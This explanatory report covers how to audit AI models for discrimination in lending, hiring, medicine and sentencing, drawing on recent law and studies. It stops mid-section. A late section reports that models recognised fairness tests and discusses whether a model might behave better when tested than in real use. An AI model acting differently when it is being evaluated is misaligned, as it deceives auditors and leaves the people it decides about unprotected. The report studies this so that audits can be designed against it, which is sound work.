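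The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued its first disparate impact rule for housing in 2013, two years before the Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Inclusive Communities*. In January HUD (2026) proposed to remove the current version and leave the standard to the courts. NFHA's *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) urged HUD to keep the rule. In August HUD also proposed to remove the provisions on discriminatory effects from its Title VI rules. HUD does not appear to have finalized either change by early December. Removing the housing rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages.

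Federal credit rules, which also cover personal loans, have likewise moved away from disparate impact liability. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### States that keep or extend the doctrine

New Jersey has gone furthest in writing the disparate impact doctrine into rules. Its regulations took effect on 15 December 2025 and cover lending, housing, employment, public accommodations and contracting. The state says they create no new liability and only set out what its anti-discrimination law already required, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. They also explain how the analysis applies to automated hiring tools, including online screening systems, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*.

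Illinois amended its Human Rights Act on 31 July 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law*, employers there will break the law from 1 January 2027 if they use criteria or methods that have a discriminatory effect, even if they don't intend it. New York also enacted a disparate impact ban in late 2025. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, reports that New York reminded lenders that its fair lending law still applies, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

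Texas's AI law, by contrast, prohibits developing or deploying a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully. National Law Review quotes a clause under which a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. A company that uses the same model in both states, with the same results, could therefore face a claim based on effects in New Jersey but not in Texas.

### Which evidence an auditor needs

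In the lender's case, incomes explain the whole 15-point gap, and a paired-input test finds no difference. Under a law that covers only intent, the test result is the most useful evidence. The outcome gap still belongs in the report because a court may consider it alongside other evidence of intent, such as emails showing that the lender chose an income rule to exclude group B.

Where unequal outcomes can be unlawful without intent, the paired-input result does not answer the claim. The lender has to explain the 15-point gap, and the auditor needs evidence for each step of the argument. The auditor can identify the practice that causes the gap by rerunning the same files and changing one component at a time, such as the income rule, the prompt or the cut-off. To justify the income rule, the lender needs data showing that income predicts repayment among its own borrowers, and it also needs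 a record of the alternatives it tested.

The outcome of a case can depend on how well the law requires an alternative to perform. Suppose another prompt would reduce the gap from 15 points to 9 but raise the default rate from 4.0% to 4.1%. If a court applied the Office of Legal Counsel's conditions to lending, the extra defaults would probably rule out the alternative because it would not be equally effective. A UK court assessing proportionality could ask whether avoiding one more default per 1,000 loans justifies a gap that is 6 points wider. An audit report should therefore give the performance and the gap for every alternative, including those that perform slightly worse.

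### Whether measuring or correcting a disparity is itself discrimination

Some federal agencies now object even to measurement. HUD argues that the risk of liability pushes organisations to conduct impact analyses, and so to consider race. In July the EEOC proposed to end the annual reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. It argued that the requirement might promote discrimination (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The fourteen attorneys general, by contrast, recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair.

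Calculating approval rates by group does not change anyone's application, so the calculation alone seems unlikely to be disparate treatment. The legal risk comes from what the organisation does with the result, and from using group data in decisions. An auditor can reduce that risk by keeping the group data away from the model and from the people who decide individual cases.

Choosing a less discriminatory model before anyone has applied is the most disputed step. The majority in *Ricci* said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that awareness of race does not by itself make a race-neutral housing policy unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter and considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.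 But in the same opinion, the Office allows courts to infer discrimination when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact. An employer can hardly avoid that inference without comparing the impact of its options.

To reduce its legal risk under either view, a lender can look for prompts and cut-offs that predict repayment better, apply them to everyone and record the business reason. It should not aim for a particular approval rate for each group.

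Correcting results after people have been judged is riskier, as New Haven found. If the lender withdrew approvals from group A because its audit showed a gap, those applicants could claim they lost their loans because of their group. Replacing the model for future applicants leaves existing approvals in place.

The 1991 Act expressly prohibits employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers can no longer defend race-conscious programmes by saying that they relied in good faith on the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

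## Unequal errors, reasons and wording

A lender can approve two groups at the same rate and still treat one of them worse in ways that approval rates don't show. It might turn away more of that group's good borrowers and approve more of its bad ones. It might also send that group vaguer reasons for denial, or letters that are harder to follow.

A model's accuracy is unequal when it makes more mistakes, or more harmful ones, about one group. Its reasons are unequal when it justifies the same decision differently for different groups. The quality of its written output is unequal when its letters, summaries or advice are less correct, clear or useful for one group.

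### Error rates and base rates

An auditor can count mistakes only by comparing the model's answers with the right ones. For a loan, the right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay, and the model can be wrong in two ways:

wrongful denial rate = people denied who would have repaid / all who would have repaid

wrongful approval rate = people approved who would have defaulted / all who would have defaulted

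Statisticians call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. The names swap when "positive" means something bad, such as a high risk of reoffending. For each rate, the gap is one group's rate minus the other's, and a model satisfies "equalised odds" when both gaps are zero. A hospital can use the same formulas for triage, counting urgent patients the model ranked as non-urgent and non-urgent patients it ranked as urgent.

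Equal error rates usually conflict with equal approval rates. The reason is the base rate, which here is the share of a group that would repay. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, with 500 applicants in each. The last two columns show two ways of treating group B:

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same approval rate as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 300 | 300 |
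| Would default | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 360 | 270 | 300 |
| Approved and would default | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| Wrongful denial rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrongful approval rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of approved who default | 5% | 13% | 21% |

With equal error rates, the approval rates differ by 14 points. To close that gap, the lender has to approve another 70 people in group B, but only 30 of the applicants it had denied there would repay. At least 40 of the new loans would default, even if the lender chose perfectly. It could instead approve fewer people in group A, but it would have to deny at least 90 people who would have repaid.

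The general rule follows from how the approval rate is made up:

approval rate = base rate × (1 − wrongful denial rate) + (1 − base rate) × wrongful approval rate

If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives:

approval gap = difference in base rates × (1 − wrongful denial rate − wrongful approval rate)

In the example this is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or the two error rates add up to 1. In the second case, the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so it is useless. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the same two exceptions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates the second with a hypothetical bank where a third of older applicants and a tenth of younger ones repay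 on time. The bank's model satisfies both kinds of equality, but only because in each age group it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

Another well-known dispute concerns the measure in the last row of the table. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was meant to be equally reliable for each race, meaning that the same prediction would be right equally often. But Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly flagged as high risk. A tool can be equally reliable for both groups and still produce this disparity when their recorded reoffending rates differ, just as equal error rates in the table leave more defaults among group B's approved borrowers.

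Statistics cannot settle which kind of equality matters most. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing base rates before relying on a test of selection rates. Base rates need scrutiny too, because they can reflect earlier unequal treatment. For example, a group may default more often because it has always paid higher interest.

### Accuracy on medical questions

Errors are easier to measure on medical exam questions, which have an answer key, than in loan decisions, because lenders rarely learn whether the people they denied would have repaid. *FairMedQA* (2025) turned 801 patient cases into 4,806 pairs of questions with the same correct answer but different patient backgrounds. The accuracy of 12 models differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

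Those gaps are large partly because of how the benchmark was built. An early version, called AMQA, had a language model rewrite each case to provoke bias, test the rewrite on GPT-4o-mini, and try again if it failed. The rewrites added many social details as well as demographic labels. In one case about a chemotherapy drug, the white patient lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally recognised cancer centre, neither of which affects how the drug works. Simply removing demographic details from the original cases did not significantly change the results of any of the five models tested at that stage. *FairMedQA* therefore measures how far irrelevant social detail can mislead a model, and ordinary medical notes would probably produce smaller gaps.

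Ahmed and Sadka found smaller gaps with simpler edits in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (January 2026), which changed only the stated sex, race or age. They tested one small model, Mistral 7B, on 4,659 questions. Accuracy differed by less than 4 points between groups, and no difference was statistically significant. The study was too small to detect gaps of that size reliably, so it does not establish equal accuracy.

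In the more recent *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to 150 exam questions and found that 20.3% of the answers from six models changed. This more alarming figure should be read with caution. It compares answers with and without the added description, so it doesn't measure a gap between groups. Some answers would have changed even without the description, because the models chose words partly at random. The additions also made some questions nonsensical, such as one about a 45-year-old white man who was also a 25-year-old woman.

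The clearest recent accuracy gap comes from how patients describe themselves. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices. The first was clinical, the second focused on money and work, and the third used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. All 12 models tested were most accurate with the clinical voice. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the first voice, 54.6% for the second and 53.1% for the third.

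In one case, a patient with a form of dementia says he does not see phantoms or spirits. Given the clinical wording, "no hallucinations", 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. Given the patient's own words, 8 of 11 chose a different dementia known for visual hallucinations.

The retellings also differed in length and detail, so the voice alone may not explain the whole gap. Singh and colleagues checked several of these differences and found that most of the gap remained. But the voices were generated by a language model, and the researchers do not treat them as representative of real communities. A hospital could repeat the test with its own patients' words. Having the model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note roughly halved the gap, although the notes sometimes contained invented details.

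### Sentencing in Chinese criminal cases

A prison sentence is measured in months, so a model's error can be small or large. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces JudiFair, a dataset for measuring such errors. The researchers varied 65 facts in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. These facts have 161 possible values, which gives 177,100 versions of the cases. The researchers left out combinations in which the fact is legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They tested 16 models with three measures.

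Inconsistency is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when a fact changes, averaged over all the facts, with more weight for facts with more cases. It is a flip rate, so it includes changes caused by the model's instability.

Bias is a shift in a consistent direction. For each fact, Hu and colleagues fitted a regression:

ln(months + 1) = effect of the case + effect of the fact + random error

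The case effect accounts for everything that versions of the same case share, such as the seriousness of the crime. The logarithm keeps a few very long sentences from dominating the result.

Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the human judges' sentences for one group than for another. The regression is similar, but it predicts the absolute difference between the model's sentence and the judges'.

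An example from the study separates bias from imbalanced inaccuracy. The real sentence is 150 months, and the model gives men 100 and women 200. This is bias against women, but the model is off by 50 months for both sexes, so there is no imbalanced inaccuracy. The other two rows below extend the example:

| Model's sentence for men | Model's sentence for women | Average gap in sentences | Gap in errors |
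|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 in both of two cases | 100 in one case, 200 in the other | 0 | 50 |

In the last row the model does not favour either sex on average, but its sentences are accurate only for men.

With randomness turned down, the models changed their sentences in more than 15% of cases on average. Of the 15 models tested at this setting, 14 had more biased facts and 14 had more facts with imbalanced inaccuracy than chance would explain. Chance alone would make about 5 of the 96 comparisons behind each model's result significant at the 0.05 level. The test assumes the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because some share a reference group. It also counts significant effects without measuring their size.

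Many of the biases resembled those other researchers have found in Chinese courts. When the defendant's sex or household registration affected the sentence, models were harsher to people registered in rural areas and generally more lenient to women. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones tended to show more bias, perhaps because they had learned the courts' biases along with the law. Increasing the randomness of the models' output made them less consistent but reduced the number of statistically significant biases, since noise can make a real gap harder to detect.

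The real sentences are a questionable standard for judging the models if the courts are biased. The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by more than five years on average, so no court should use these models for sentencing, even if their errors were equal across groups. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and do not reason at length before answering, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

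### Denial reasons in the mortgage audit

Agarwal and colleagues examined reasons as well as decisions in their mortgage audit, published in November 2026. They began with real 2023 applications that lenders in five US states had denied, each with the lender's reasons on record. Every application came from a neighbourhood that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian.

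For each application, they looked for a neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had nearly the same relative income (within 10%). They dropped applications without a match, which left 8,373 pairs. The applicant's income, debts and loan were identical in both versions, and only the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income changed. Testing both versions of each application with four prompts on four models gave 267,936 evaluations.

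The table gives the results for the plain prompt. The 15 combinations are three minority groups in each of five states:

| Model | Average gap in denial rates (points) | Combinations with significantly more denials for the minority version | Combinations with significantly more reasons for the minority version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
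| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The largest gap, 20.6 points when calculated from unrounded rates, was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white ones.

Agarwal and colleagues compared reasons for denial only in pairs where the model had denied both versions, so that both sets of reasons came from the same applicants. They then checked whether the minority version tended to get more reasons, and whether it got each particular reason more often.

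Mistral-7B would nearly have passed an audit of decisions alone. It denied 20.9% of both the minority and white versions for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority versions and 2.56 for the white ones. It cited "Other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the white ones. That comparison involves at most 78 pairs, but the minority version also got "Other" significantly more often in 10 other combinations.

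An applicant denied for a high debt-to-income ratio knows what to fix or dispute, but one given only "other" as the reason does not. US lenders must by law give specific reasons.

Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the prompt. It contained no information about credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of the minority versions and 45.9% of the white ones in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for the minority version in 13 of 15 combinations, although both versions had the same ratio of loan to property value.

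The models' reasons often differed from the lenders'. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's reasons and the lender's by dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lender cited debt and collateral and the model cited debt, collateral, credit history and "Other", the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the four models, the overlap was usually slightly lower for the minority version, which suggests that the lender had not given many of the added reasons.

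The size of these gaps is weak evidence about lending in general. Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so it probably included many weak or borderline cases, in which a slight influence can change the decision. The study also cannot show how often the models turn away people who would repay. The prompts lacked credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright, which a lender has little reason to do. The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and a bank would more likely use a larger one.

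### Whether anti-bias instructions help

The other three prompts each added an instruction. One told the model to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. Another told it to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics. The last cast it as a fair lending examiner and called any influence from neighbourhood demographics illegal. The average gaps in denial rates, in percentage points, were:

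| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Comply with the Act | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in every model. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best, more than halving the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, but the gap for Qwen2.5-7B grew slightly.

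The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Under the plain prompt, the models gave "Other" significantly more often for the minority version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 when they were told to comply with the Act and to 29 with the examiner role, but fell to 15 when they were told to ignore the neighbourhood. Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer specific reasons and more "Other" for the minority versions when told to comply with the Act. Llama-3.1-8B showed no gap in citing credit history under the plain prompt, but when told to ignore the neighbourhood, it cited credit history more often for the minority version in 10 of 15 combinations.

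Bowen and colleagues had more success with a short instruction to GPT-4 Turbo, perhaps because their prompts stated race outright or because the model was more capable. Agarwal and colleagues' weaker result is also open to doubt because they did not use the message format on which their models were trained, so the models may have followed the instructions less closely.

In medicine, Singh and colleagues told models to ignore how patients expressed themselves. This removed only 14% of the accuracy gap, and it did so by making answers to prompts in the clinical voice less accurate.

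A lender can try an anti-bias instruction but should then retest both the decisions and the reasons. Deleting the minority share from the file is more direct than asking the model to ignore it, although an address can still act as a proxy.

### Scoring free text

The mortgage models picked their reasons from a numbered list. Most letters, summaries and medical notes have no such list, so someone has to turn the text into data.

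The simplest method is to search for keywords. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave models the same symptoms for men and women and searched the written diagnoses for certain terms. In every trial with a woman aged 25 or 38, Gemini 3.5 Flash diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure in the skull without a known cause). For men, it diagnosed raised pressure in general and listed a mass as a possible cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed idiopathic intracranial hypertension in all 30 of the 25-year-old women and sent only two to the emergency room.

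This condition is more common in young women, so a model has some reason to suggest it. But doctors diagnose it only after a scan has ruled out a mass, and a woman sent home might not get that scan in time. An audit that recorded only the level of urgency would have found the gap but not its cause.

Software can also compare the tone, length or reading level of two texts. Young and Matthews describe an earlier study that gave ChatGPT the records of 100 patients with HIV, changing only the patients' race, and compared the sentiment and readability of the results. Purkayastha and colleagues converted explanations into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. Such measures can show that two texts differ, but not which one is better.

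Someone has to read a text to judge its quality. Suppose the lender's auditor has 200 denial letters from 100 paired files and wants to know whether one group gets worse letters. The auditor replaces names and pronouns with neutral placeholders, shuffles the letters, and has two people score them without knowing which version each came from. The auditor then compares the scores within each pair. The blinding is sometimes incomplete, because a letter may still mention a church or a neighbourhood that hints at the group.

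A rubric, which is a fixed list of questions, makes the scores more consistent. For a denial letter, it could ask:

- Does the letter name a specific fact from the file?
- Is that fact correct?
- Does it support the denial?
- Does the letter tell the applicant what would have to change?

A rubric can miss faults that its author did not foresee, such as a condescending tone, so raters also need space for comments.

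The auditor should check whether the raters agree more often than chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater calls 80% of the letters specific, and they agree on 90% of all the letters. By chance they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

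Experts can disagree badly when the question is vague. Singh and colleagues asked three physicians to rate the realism of 300 patient stories from 1 to 5. Their agreement was −0.014 on a similar scale, partly because one physician gave every story a 5. Without that physician, agreement was still only 0.226.

Auditors often use another language model as the judge because it can score thousands of texts cheaply. The choice of judge can change the result. Singh and colleagues had three versions of Gemini look for medically relevant details that the clinical retellings had added. The three versions found them in 23%, 38% and 61% of the retellings.

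A judging model can also be biased. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tests for this by having models grade medical answers attributed to a "female doctor" or a "male doctor". An auditor can run the same kind of test on the lender's letters. Suppose the judge gives group A's letters an average of 4.1 out of 5 and group B's 3.8. If adding a group B name to an otherwise identical letter lowers its score by 0.2, about two-thirds of the apparent gap comes from the judge. Removing the names before scoring avoids this bias, but dialect or biographical details may still affect the judge's scores.

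The judge should also be a different model from the one under audit. Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for stereotypes in explanations by six models, including GPT-4o-mini itself. The judge flagged 3,128 explanations, 62% of them under "Other", and no clinician checked any of them. The flags may help a reviewer decide what to read first, but they do not measure how common stereotypes are.

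To check a judging model, the auditor can have people score a random sample of letters from each group and compare their scores with the model's. The comparison has to be separate for each group, because a model that agrees with people on 90% of letters overall could still make most of its mistakes on one group's letters.

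## How far an audit's verdict can be trusted

An auditor can count outcomes, errors and reasons correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. Random variation in the model's answers can hide a real gap between groups or look like one, and a test that differs from the live system can miss the problem.

### The noise floor

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured an AI agent's noise floor, which is how often its answers change when the input doesn't. The agent handles emergency cases in stages, from triage to prescribing and referral. They gave it 16 invented cases ten times each, with identical wording, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. When they compared every pair of runs of the same case, the decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons.

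The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, which may explain part of that instability. Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor for each model and each decision, using more than a handful of cases. An earlier estimate from four cases was 13.6%.

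Making the model always choose the most likely word reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. With this setting, three of four models on the researchers' own computer gave the same decisions every time, but a model hosted by an outside company still changed 2.3% of its decisions, compared with about 10% at a more random setting. Hosting services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the noise in the main agent. An audit that uses either method doesn't measure the noise of a live system that runs each file once with random word choice.

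In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions from those for a reference patient. This is weak evidence of bias, because repeating the reference description unchanged altered 5 of the 24. The researchers also found that one step of the reference patient's prompt had different wording, so they drew no conclusion about bias from the pilot.

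### When 14% of answers change with the group and 12% change anyway

Suppose the lender's auditor swaps the name on each file and the decision changes in 14% of pairs. Sending identical files twice changes it in 12%. It is tempting to conclude that the name creates a gap of 2 percentage points, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate follows a different rule:

flip rate = noise floor + average of δ²

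Here δ is the difference between a file's probability of denial in its two versions, and the noise floor is the average for both versions. The 2-point excess means that the average of δ² is 0.02. At least three kinds of model would produce these figures:

| How the model behaves | Noise floor | Flip rate | Gap in denial rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never denies the majority version, but denies each minority version with a probability of 14% | 12% | 14% | 14 points |
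| Always denies only the minority version in 2% of files, and ignores the name in the rest | 12% | 14% | 2 points |
| Behaves as in the first row for half the files, and the other way round for the other half | 12% | 14% | 0 |

The excess is also uncertain. If each rate comes from 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 3 points.

A flip rate no higher than the noise floor doesn't demonstrate equal treatment. If changing the name raised every file's probability of denial by 10 points, the flip rate would rise by only 1 point. To detect the gap, the auditor needs a test that uses the direction of the flips, such as McNemar's, which remains valid when the model is noisy.

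### How many pairs an audit needs

The approximate number of pairs needed is:

n = 7.85 × d / Δ²

Here d is the share of pairs that disagree and Δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The formula assumes one run of each version, a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the audit would detect a gap of Δ four times out of five.

The formula comes from scoring each pair 1 if the model denies only the minority version, −1 if it denies only the majority version, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, and its standard error is about √(d/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and 2.80² is about 7.85.

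| Share of pairs that disagree | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,930 pairs | 980 | 250 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,930 | 980 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many pairs. Auditing a noisier model also takes more pairs. In the example above, where 14% of pairs disagree, the auditor would need about 2,750 pairs to detect a 2-point gap.

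Bellibatlu and colleagues ran simulations to check the power of McNemar's test, assuming an agent as stable as their main one. When they shifted the probability by 10 points in the same direction in every case, the test detected the shift 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and almost never with 16. When they shifted it up in half the cases and down in the other half, the test detected the shift only 5% of the time even with 300 cases. This is another reason to analyze each type of case separately.

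### Whether rating and ranking give opposite answers

Even a large audit's verdict may depend on whether the models rate cases one at a time or rank them together. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that signalled race and sex. When the models rated each request separately from 1 to 5, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants also had a small advantage. When the models ranked several requests together, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions below white applicants, and Black applicants did about as well as white applicants.

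The models also divided $10,000 among applicants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the typical model always split the money equally. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each applicant a different story, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Random variation may account for part of this increase, because the disguised requests varied more and the averages measure the size of each model's gap but not its direction. The cause of the hardship had a larger effect, with people whose problems came from outside events receiving $469 more than people who had caused their own.

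Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. They combined 12 invented applications in each field with 40 names from Lukk's study. Five models current in September 2026 (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked applications in groups of four. Including follow-up experiments, they made 40,726 requests to models.

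Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the difference between Black and white job applicants would reverse between rating and ranking. They found no sign of a reversal. The estimated difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which doesn't rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

Vohra and Ravikiran also compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, in all three fields and all three formats. None of these 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. However, Black applicants may have had a small advantage in the ratings, of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction, and the researchers acknowledge that a small, consistent advantage would fit the data.

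An applicant's place in the list affected their ranking about as much as any demographic difference did. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher (0.094 standard deviations), while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are insufficient to tell which effect is larger. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first could mistake the advantage of being listed first for racial bias, so each group should appear equally often in each position.

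The researchers nearly produced a false finding. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one version. But their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

### Planted controls

An audit that finds no disparity may have been unable to detect one. A planted control checks for this by adding a disparity of known size to the test data. For example, a lender's auditor could take the results for 1,000 pairs of applications, change 30 approvals of the minority applicant's version to denials, and check that the analysis finds an extra gap of about 3 points.

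Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Estimate from the analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rose with the planted disparity, but only the two larger ones were distinguishable from zero. The analysis could therefore have missed a penalty as small as the one Lukk reported.

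A control that alters the results checks only the analysis, so it cannot reveal that the model failed to detect the names. To check the whole test, the auditor can instruct a copy of the system to treat one group worse and see whether the audit finds the unequal treatment.

### Equivalence bounds

An equivalence bound is the largest difference between groups that the data have not ruled out. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between groups. The bound is the end of the interval farther from zero. If it falls inside the margin, the auditor can conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

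Suppose the lender tests 2,000 pairs and 200 disagree, 100 in each direction. The measured gap is zero and the equivalence bound is about 1.2 points. If the lender tests only 200 pairs and 20 disagree, 10 in each direction, the gap is still zero but the bound is 3.7 points. Neither audit shows a significant difference under McNemar's test, but only the larger one would satisfy a margin of 2 points.

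Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published gaps as their margins. The bound for hiring ratings was 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. Their first sample of hiring rankings was too small, so they collected 3,000 more, which lowered the bound to 0.052 positions, inside the margin of 0.067. They decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first estimate, and report them separately from the planned comparisons.

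For lending and triage rankings, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so a penalty of the size Lukk found remains possible in both. The bounds also leave out variation between runs, although Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a hosted model's output can vary even at its least random setting.

The study was also limited to names as cues, and its 12 applications per field cannot represent the variety of real files. The models could give applicants equal ranks, so the results may not apply to systems that force a strict order. When the researchers reran Lukk's original requests on their five models, both gaps were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may come from something about the charity requests, or it may be too small to matter elsewhere.

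### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a fairness test might behave better than it would in normal use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the request was for. When the request was to rank identical applications under different racial names, the models identified it as a fairness test every time when given multiple-choice answers, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

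The multiple-choice question also suggested the answer. It led models to label 74% of rankings as fairness tests even when all the names signalled the same race and sex and the applications differed in quality. When models answered in their own words, the figure for these rankings was only 5%. It was 2% for rankings that hid a racial comparison among applications of different quality, and zero for applications shown one at a time. A model's later description of a request doesn't prove that recognising a test affected its original answer.

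Lukk suggested recognition of the test as one explanation for the equal splits, because models rarely split the money equally when requests differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause is a plausible reason to give someone more money. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better comparison, in which applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked these equally too, so equal ranks do not show that a model is hiding a racial preference. The models also called these rankings fairness tests 89% of the time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of recognition from that of otherwise identical content.

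Showing a model four copies of the same loan file is therefore a poor test. The lender's auditor can instead send the two versions in separate requests, mixed in with ordinary files and in the format the live system uses.

### Tests that miss what happens in use

Passing a bias test is weak evidence that a model is fair if the test measures the wrong thing. Zollo and colleagues illustrated this in 2024 with four experiments on models that are now obsolete.

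In the first experiment, the researchers generated 250 résumés for social workers and gave each one four names, typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small models summarised the applications. The researchers measured summary quality with ROUGE, which scores how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups. A larger model then acted as the hiring manager. Using summaries from Llama-2-7B, which had the best average ROUGE score, it selected white applicants about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumé. When Llama-2-7B wasn't given the names, the largest gap between groups fell from 5.2 points to 2.

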